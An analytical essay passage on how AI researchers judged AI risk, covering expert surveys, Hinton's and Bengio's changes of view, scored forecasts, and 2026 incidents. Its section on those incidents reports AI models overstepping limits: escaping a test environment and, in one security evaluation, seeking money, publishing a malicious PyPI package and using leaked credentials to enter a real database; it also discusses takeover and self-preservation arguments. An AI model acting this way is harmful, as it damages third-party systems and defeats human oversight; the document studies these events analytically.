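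Dietterich's point about the assumption is correct, and newspapers often leave it out. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would then be disastrous, puts the overall risk at 5% but would answer 10%. Grace and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking directly for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This question did not assume that HLMI would exist, and the median answer was still 5%.

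Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A respondent who writes 5% without any particular chain of events in mind is reporting a feeling, and averaging thousands of such answers does not produce a risk assessment. Grace replies that it is still worth knowing whether researchers consider the danger real, even if other surveys should ask about other things. That is a good defence of the surveys as evidence about opinion, but not as evidence about the danger itself. Grace and colleagues also say that their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions.

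Some critics noted that only a fraction of participants had answered the questions about extinction. In 2022, one version of the question received 149 answers from 738 respondents. AI Impacts explains that it assigned people to different versions at random to keep the survey short. In 2023, at least 90% of the people shown each ordinary question answered it, and 95% of all respondents answered some version of the extinction question. Splitting respondents at random makes the results for each version less precise but does not bias them. This defence is convincing for 2023, but it does not address the much higher drop-out rate in 2022.

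Funding for the 2022 and 2023 surveys came from Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority in 2015, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American also lists Effective Altruism Funds as a backer of AI Impacts. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the effective altruism movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk.

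Grace replied that such work was easy to fund, so she had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each, to persuade people without strong opinions to take part. In 2022 she had also tried invitations with different combinations of logos from Oxford, Bostrom's institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and with no logos. Each version brought in 8% or 9% of recipients before reminders. She admits this was not a careful experiment, but a famous safety organisation's logo did not obviously attract more people. According to the paper's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the team registered its analysis in advance, which limits the scope for choosing convenient results afterwards.

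None of this addresses the subtler influence a sponsor can have through the choice of questions. People who worry about extinction fund surveys that ask about extinction, and the answers make news. A team with different interests might have asked the same researchers different questions.

### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. The team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words.

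| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the field of AI safety. The figure does count against the idea that researchers talk mostly about existential risk, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts results. If ten researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misinformation at 90%, all ten might name misinformation as their main worry. Existential risk would then score zero even though none of them had dismissed it.

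The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The last four rows of the table, which all concern AI that people cannot control or that leaves them without a role, add up to 10.4%, about as much as malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories. Misuse should be counted just as broadly, and Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or careless use. A substantial minority therefore worried about losing control of AI, but many more worried about what people might do with it on purpose or by mistake.

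In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about eleven worrying scenarios and found much the same order of concern, though the two teams disagree sharply about method. False information ranked first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and the manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their London survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are right. The higher one is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one on the 4,260 whose answers the team used. The 7.6% is the closer match to how AI Impacts calculates the 15% response rate for its own survey, and it is still lower. The London survey also offered no payment, so people with something to say about AI may have been more likely to reply. Nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the 3.4%.

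Of the London researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a similar result from the Pew Research Center's comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic but shared the public's wish for more regulation.

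Many researchers were both optimistic and worried about AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which the London paper also summarises, Bao and colleagues found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Sorting researchers into optimists and doomsayers, as many newspaper articles did in 2015, would misdescribe most of them.

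Researchers were still complaining about loud voices. The London team wrote that researchers' varied views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). Some of those people now ran AI companies, so the complaint was no longer just about outsiders.

### The newest surveys

The wording of a survey question can make researchers sound either complacent or alarmed. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people out of a target group of 6,323 took part. Of those who answered the yes-or-no question, 36% agreed, so a clear majority was against the idea. If the survey had asked for a probability instead, the median might again have been 5%.

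The AAAI surveyed researchers for its panel report, AAAI (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 respondents thought simply scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing general intelligence directly. The second result is weak evidence of support for caution, because few people would choose an unacceptable balance.

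Interviews from August and September 2025 suggest that an idea Chollet had called impossible was becoming a common concern among leading researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They agreed that AI might improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it cannot represent the field, and Krueger had been worried about extinction since before he entered the field. This difference between academics and company researchers is still interesting, because the company researchers were closest to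 the most advanced systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to what Dietterich wanted, since it asks experts how likely specific events are by set dates. The experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Anyone can check in 2040 whether that happened, whereas a forecast of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome has no date on which to check it.

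AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the series of identically worded surveys ends in 2023. The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. The rise from 35% to more than half may not reflect a change in opinion, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress and the later survey only the most advanced systems, and a researcher could support slowing one without the other.

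## Researchers who changed their minds, and how the predictions fared

Surveys mostly sample different people at different times, so they cannot show whether a particular researcher changed their mind. But many of the practitioners who argued about AI risk between 2014 and 2018 made dated statements and have kept commenting since, so their earlier and later views can be compared. Hinton and Bengio became two of the most prominent people warning about AI. LeCun, Ng and Brooks stayed critical of such warnings, and Etzioni conceded some points but did not join those giving them.

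### Hinton and Bengio

In 2015 Hinton talked to Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London, with a reporter nearby. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He already thought it would turn out badly, because governments would use it to terrorise people, but admitted he did the research anyway because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. When the reporter asked whether people could control AI, he said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

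So Hinton had accepted a central part of the argument years before he became known for it. In May 2023, just after he left Google to speak freely, Fortune (2023) quoted him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had changed his estimate of when this would happen, and now thought it was very close.

Geoffrey Hinton gave MIT Technology Review a technical reason for changing his mind. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that it might have a better way of learning than the brain has. Digital networks can also pool what they learn. If 1,000 identical copies are each trained on a different book, they can share the resulting changes to their connections, so every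 copy learns from all 1,000 books.

PPC Land reported that by April 2025 Hinton expected superintelligence within 4 to 19 years, between 2029 and 2044. Even 2044 is 26 years before 2070, the earliest date he had mentioned to Bostrom. His reasoning about control had changed much less. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman quotes him describing "get more control" as a subgoal that helps with almost all goals, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in plainer words.

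Hinton doesn't credit Bostrom, Musk or Hawking in any of these remarks. He told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about the risks. He has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him regretting the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" about those odds.

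Geoffrey Hinton's forecasts deserve some suspicion. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need plenty of them. In October 2026 he answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The following month he shared the stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), both men warned that the time left to make AI safe was shrinking fast. A few days later, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported another warning.

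Bengio changed his public position more than Hinton did. In 2015 he had complained about "claims of extreme danger to humanity". In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and Hinton had revised their estimates of how far off human-level AI was, from decades or centuries to a few years or decades. Krueger recalls that Bengio had accepted years earlier that the concern was valid but thought other problems were more pressing. If Krueger is right, Bengio's change, like Hinton's, was mostly about timing and priority.

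*Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) compared six long interviews with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun from 2023 to 2025. Hinton and Bengio both spoke of existential threats and timelines of roughly 5 to 20 years. Bengio compared current research to "playing apprentice sorcerer", the story Wiener had used in 1960. Bojić counted 28 passages on existential and long-term risk in Hinton's interviews and five in LeCun's. The counts depend partly on what the interviewers asked, and one person did all the coding.

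Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions within months of ChatGPT's release and more than eight years after Musk's remark about demons, so the technology is a much more likely cause than the celebrities' warnings. But both men had heard the argument before. Bostrom had talked to Hinton in person, and Krueger had argued with Bengio at length by email.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

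On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Gates, one of the famous outsiders of 2015, also endorsed the statement, whose best-known signatories were practitioners.

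The 2023 statement left signatories much less room for interpretation than the 2015 open letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Heaven for *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that the organisers had avoided "existential risk" because it can mean different things to different people. They chose "extinction" so that nobody would think they meant damage to the economy. Signatories also had to agree that the problem was a priority, which most surveyed researchers had been unwilling to say about Russell's version of it.

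Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people in AI had worried privately. That suggests people had kept quiet because the worry wasn't respectable, though Hendrycks was promoting his own statement and the signatories were self-selected.

Critics attacked the signatories' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The suspicion is fair for company heads, who might gain from making their products sound powerful. It fits Hinton and Bengio badly, since Hinton had just given up his job at Google and Bengio was a university professor. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a better objection when she said there was no more evidence than in 1950 that AI would pose these risks. Machines had obviously become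 more capable since then, but she was right that greater capability alone is not evidence of danger.

### LeCun, Ng, Brooks and Etzioni

LeCun called talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous" that June. In the 2024 interviews that Bojić studied, he accepted that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but said they would not try to dominate anyone without "hard-wired drives", which engineers could leave out. He had told the BBC much the same years earlier. Bojić meant to pair a recent interview with an older one for each man, but both of LeCun's date from 2024, so the study cannot show whether his views had changed.

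In 2015 Ng's main objection was that the danger from AI was too distant to work on. In 2023 he made a stronger claim, writing that he did not see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction, and he went to talk to people who did, including Hinton. That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading the fear because they wanted rules that would burden their smaller competitors.

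Brooks has done more than anyone else in the debate to make his predictions easy to check. He published a dated list on his blog on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every New Year since. He did not expect a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. GPT-4 did not impress him much. He told IEEE Spectrum in May 2023 that it was good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what an answer should be.

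Etzioni's position is the hardest to classify. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that many of the disagreements "come down to what time scale you are thinking about", and that he would not rule out being wrong. He asked for evidence. In February 2020, in MIT Technology Review, he proposed several "canaries", milestones that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching. They included fully self-driving cars and machines that could formulate their own learning problems. He thought the canaries would leave ample time to prepare.

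Etzioni had compared AI to a calculator, so it was a concession for him to treat the danger as something to watch for. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, which partly meets one of his warning signs. In 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that helped people detect faked political images and recordings. He seems to have stayed more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

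None of these four credits an outsider with changing his mind, which is unsurprising since three of them did not change it.

### Scoring the forecasts

In 2015 a statement like "AI is decades away" was nearly impossible to check. Grace and colleagues got more useful forecasts in 2016 by asking when AI would reach each of 32 specific milestones. They put each question to a random group of at least 24 researchers and defined most of the milestones in enough detail to score. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years, and the dates for most of those forecasts have now passed. The five milestones below have unusually clear definitions, but they are not a random sample.

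| Milestone | People asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 3 years (2019) | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 30 | 5.6 years (2022) | Late |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 42 | 9.6 years (2026) | About 3 years early |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 years (2050) | About 24 years early |
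| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 31 | 43.4 years (2059) | Proofs more than 30 years early, choice of theorems less clear |

The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant programs that look for copied passages. A language model's essay passes these because its wording is new, though detectors that look for AI writing are a different test. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays and is taken by American students at the end of high school.

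The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90. The model used far more computation than a student could do in the six-hour exam, but the definition requires only performance as good as the best entrants' and sets no time limit.

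The definition for research mathematics is much stricter. The system has to work "routinely and autonomously", and it has to generate the theorems as well as prove them. In late May 2026 Hinton told an audience in New York that an AI had that morning proved a theorem of Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. AI systems proved much more famous conjectures that autumn, so even this forecast began to look cautious. These proofs easily meet the standard of a top journal. But Erdős, not the machine, had chosen the problem, so a strict judge could still say that AI had not met the requirement to generate the theorems.

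The laundry forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. In 2022, when it fell due, a robotic system called SpeedFolding set what its developers called a record by folding 30 to 40 garments an hour. A shop employee who takes 20 seconds per shirt folds 180 an hour. Robots in company demonstrations in 2025 folded better but were still slow. The Angry Birds forecast was also too optimistic. In *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2023), Xue and colleagues tested programs on physical puzzles in an Angry Birds game and found that all of them performed far below humans.

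Researchers underestimated AI's progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in the physical world. Brooks's record is better than his reputation among AI safety advocates suggests. In 2014 he said that dexterity, among other abilities, would take a very long time, and in September 2025 he was still arguing that humanoid robots would not learn it by the methods their makers were using. His 2017 example about reading code has held up much less well.

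A median forecast is also easy to judge too harshly. A median of 33.8 years means an even chance that the event happens sooner. If the chance of a machine matching the best Putnam entrants were the same each year until it happened, there would be an 18% chance of it happening within 9.5 years (1 − 0.5^(9.5/33.8)). An event with an 18% chance is modestly surprising, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters were incompetent.

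Individual researchers were often confident that major advances in AI were far off. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe a picture would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions. Poggio answered that the network did not understand what it saw, though he conceded that human intelligence might work the same way, "in which case I am wrong". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called AI "eons away". Etzioni said in 2015 that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, and ChatGPT appeared seven years later. He presumably meant human-level AI, but "remotely like" would also cover much weaker systems.

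Still, events have not refuted everything the sceptics said about timing. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and Brooks's "centuries" referred to malevolent AI, not to AI that can prove theorems. LeCun said decades, and he may turn out to be right. But confidence that advanced AI is far off has collapsed. Etzioni considered full AI before 2039 less likely than a catastrophic asteroid strike, and hardly anyone would agree with him now.

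### Machines without drives

LeCun's claim that machines have no drives unless engineers add them met a real test in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later came Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during security tests. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions told it that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. In September, Anthropic described what the model then did:

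1. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain piece of software, and that nobody had yet registered the software's name on PyPI, the main public library for programs in the Python language.
2. It decided to publish a malicious program under that name and wait for the company to install it.
3. To open a PyPI account it needed an email address, and for that it wanted a phone number. It tried out payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy one, then found a free email service that did not ask for a number.
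4. It published the program. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

The model looked for money to get a phone number for its task, though nobody had given it the goal of acquiring money. This is the second step of Russell's argument, that a capable system acquires resources because they help with whatever it has to do. This detail clearly favours Russell over LeCun.

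Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the incidents. LeCun can fairly cite this, since the models showed no ambition to dominate anyone. But it doesn't count against Russell, because his argument depends only on the goal that people supply.

LeCun has a better case on self-preservation. An early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so did not work. Anthropic also replayed an incident involving an internal research model, this time offering it a way to quit without penalty. It always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Russell had expected capable systems to resist being switched off, and these models did nearly the opposite. But their tasks had already become impossible, so they lost nothing by quitting.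 The widget factory would be a harder test, because it loses a day's output when the staff switch it off.

Brooks had argued that a machine clever enough to do great harm would understand the trouble it was causing, and he assumed that it would then hold back. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident count against that assumption. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the program, the share of replays containing a statement or suspicion that the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model carried on stayed at about 45%. Brooks's assumption fared better when they inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. The model then never published the program by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

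The case also bears on LeCun's argument that engineers would have to be very stupid to let a disaster happen. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task and one without. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. The engineers were not stupid. They made a more ordinary mistake than building a car without brakes when they weighed safety against convenience with poor evidence about both.

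They also made progress afterwards, as LeCun would have expected. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated. That makes their figures hard to interpret, but it is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as simulated.

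All of this comes from Anthropic, which was examining its own products. In July it accepted that the models were sincere when they called the internet a simulation, but it withdrew that judgement in September. It has since agreed to let METR, an outside organisation, investigate. The incidents were also far less serious than human extinction. The models had instructions to hack something, the usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new software to inspect it. PyPI removed the program within an hour.

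### Timing, argument and priority

Fast progress is direct evidence against the claim that capable AI was far away, but it does not settle whether Russell's argument was right. If machines far more capable than people arrive in 2035 and do what people want, Brooks will have been wrong about timing and the worriers wrong about the danger. Brooks could also be right about timing, and the machines could still kill everyone when they arrive in 2235. Proofs and exam results do not show whether a machine is safe. The 2026 incidents are more relevant because they show how machines behave when something blocks their path to a goal, and the record there is mixed.

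Consciousness is still a distraction here, as it was in 2014. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton's New York talk that language models are not "beings" but interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg thinks that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. But Mythos 5 entered the security company's database whether or not it was conscious. Hinton's stronger point in the same talk was that companies are racing to build the smartest AI they can, and that such a race is unlikely to produce machines that care about people. Musk told the governors something similar in 2017.

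Whether researchers were wrong to give the problem low priority depends on what they knew at the time, and the 2016 survey gives a good idea of that. Its combined forecast put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A straight line between those two points gives about 22% for 20 years. Anyone who thought safety research would take 20 years should therefore have seen a more than one-in-five chance that work begun that summer would finish too late. That was a good reason to start in 2016, and would have been even if deep learning had stalled the following year.

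Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work is harder to judge. The best evidence against it is the 2017 backflip experiment, because OpenAI later used the same basic method, learning from people's choices between pairs of answers, to make ChatGPT follow instructions. But research on programs that prove their successors safe has had no comparable use in language models. Some early work was bound to focus on the wrong kind of system, because nobody in 2015 knew that the most capable systems would learn mainly by predicting text. Even the faster-than-expected progress supports Ng a little, since it came from a kind of system that few early safety researchers had in mind.

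Ng's decision to work on other things still looks defensible. Machine learning researchers as a whole gave the problem low priority despite their own forecasts, which is harder to defend.
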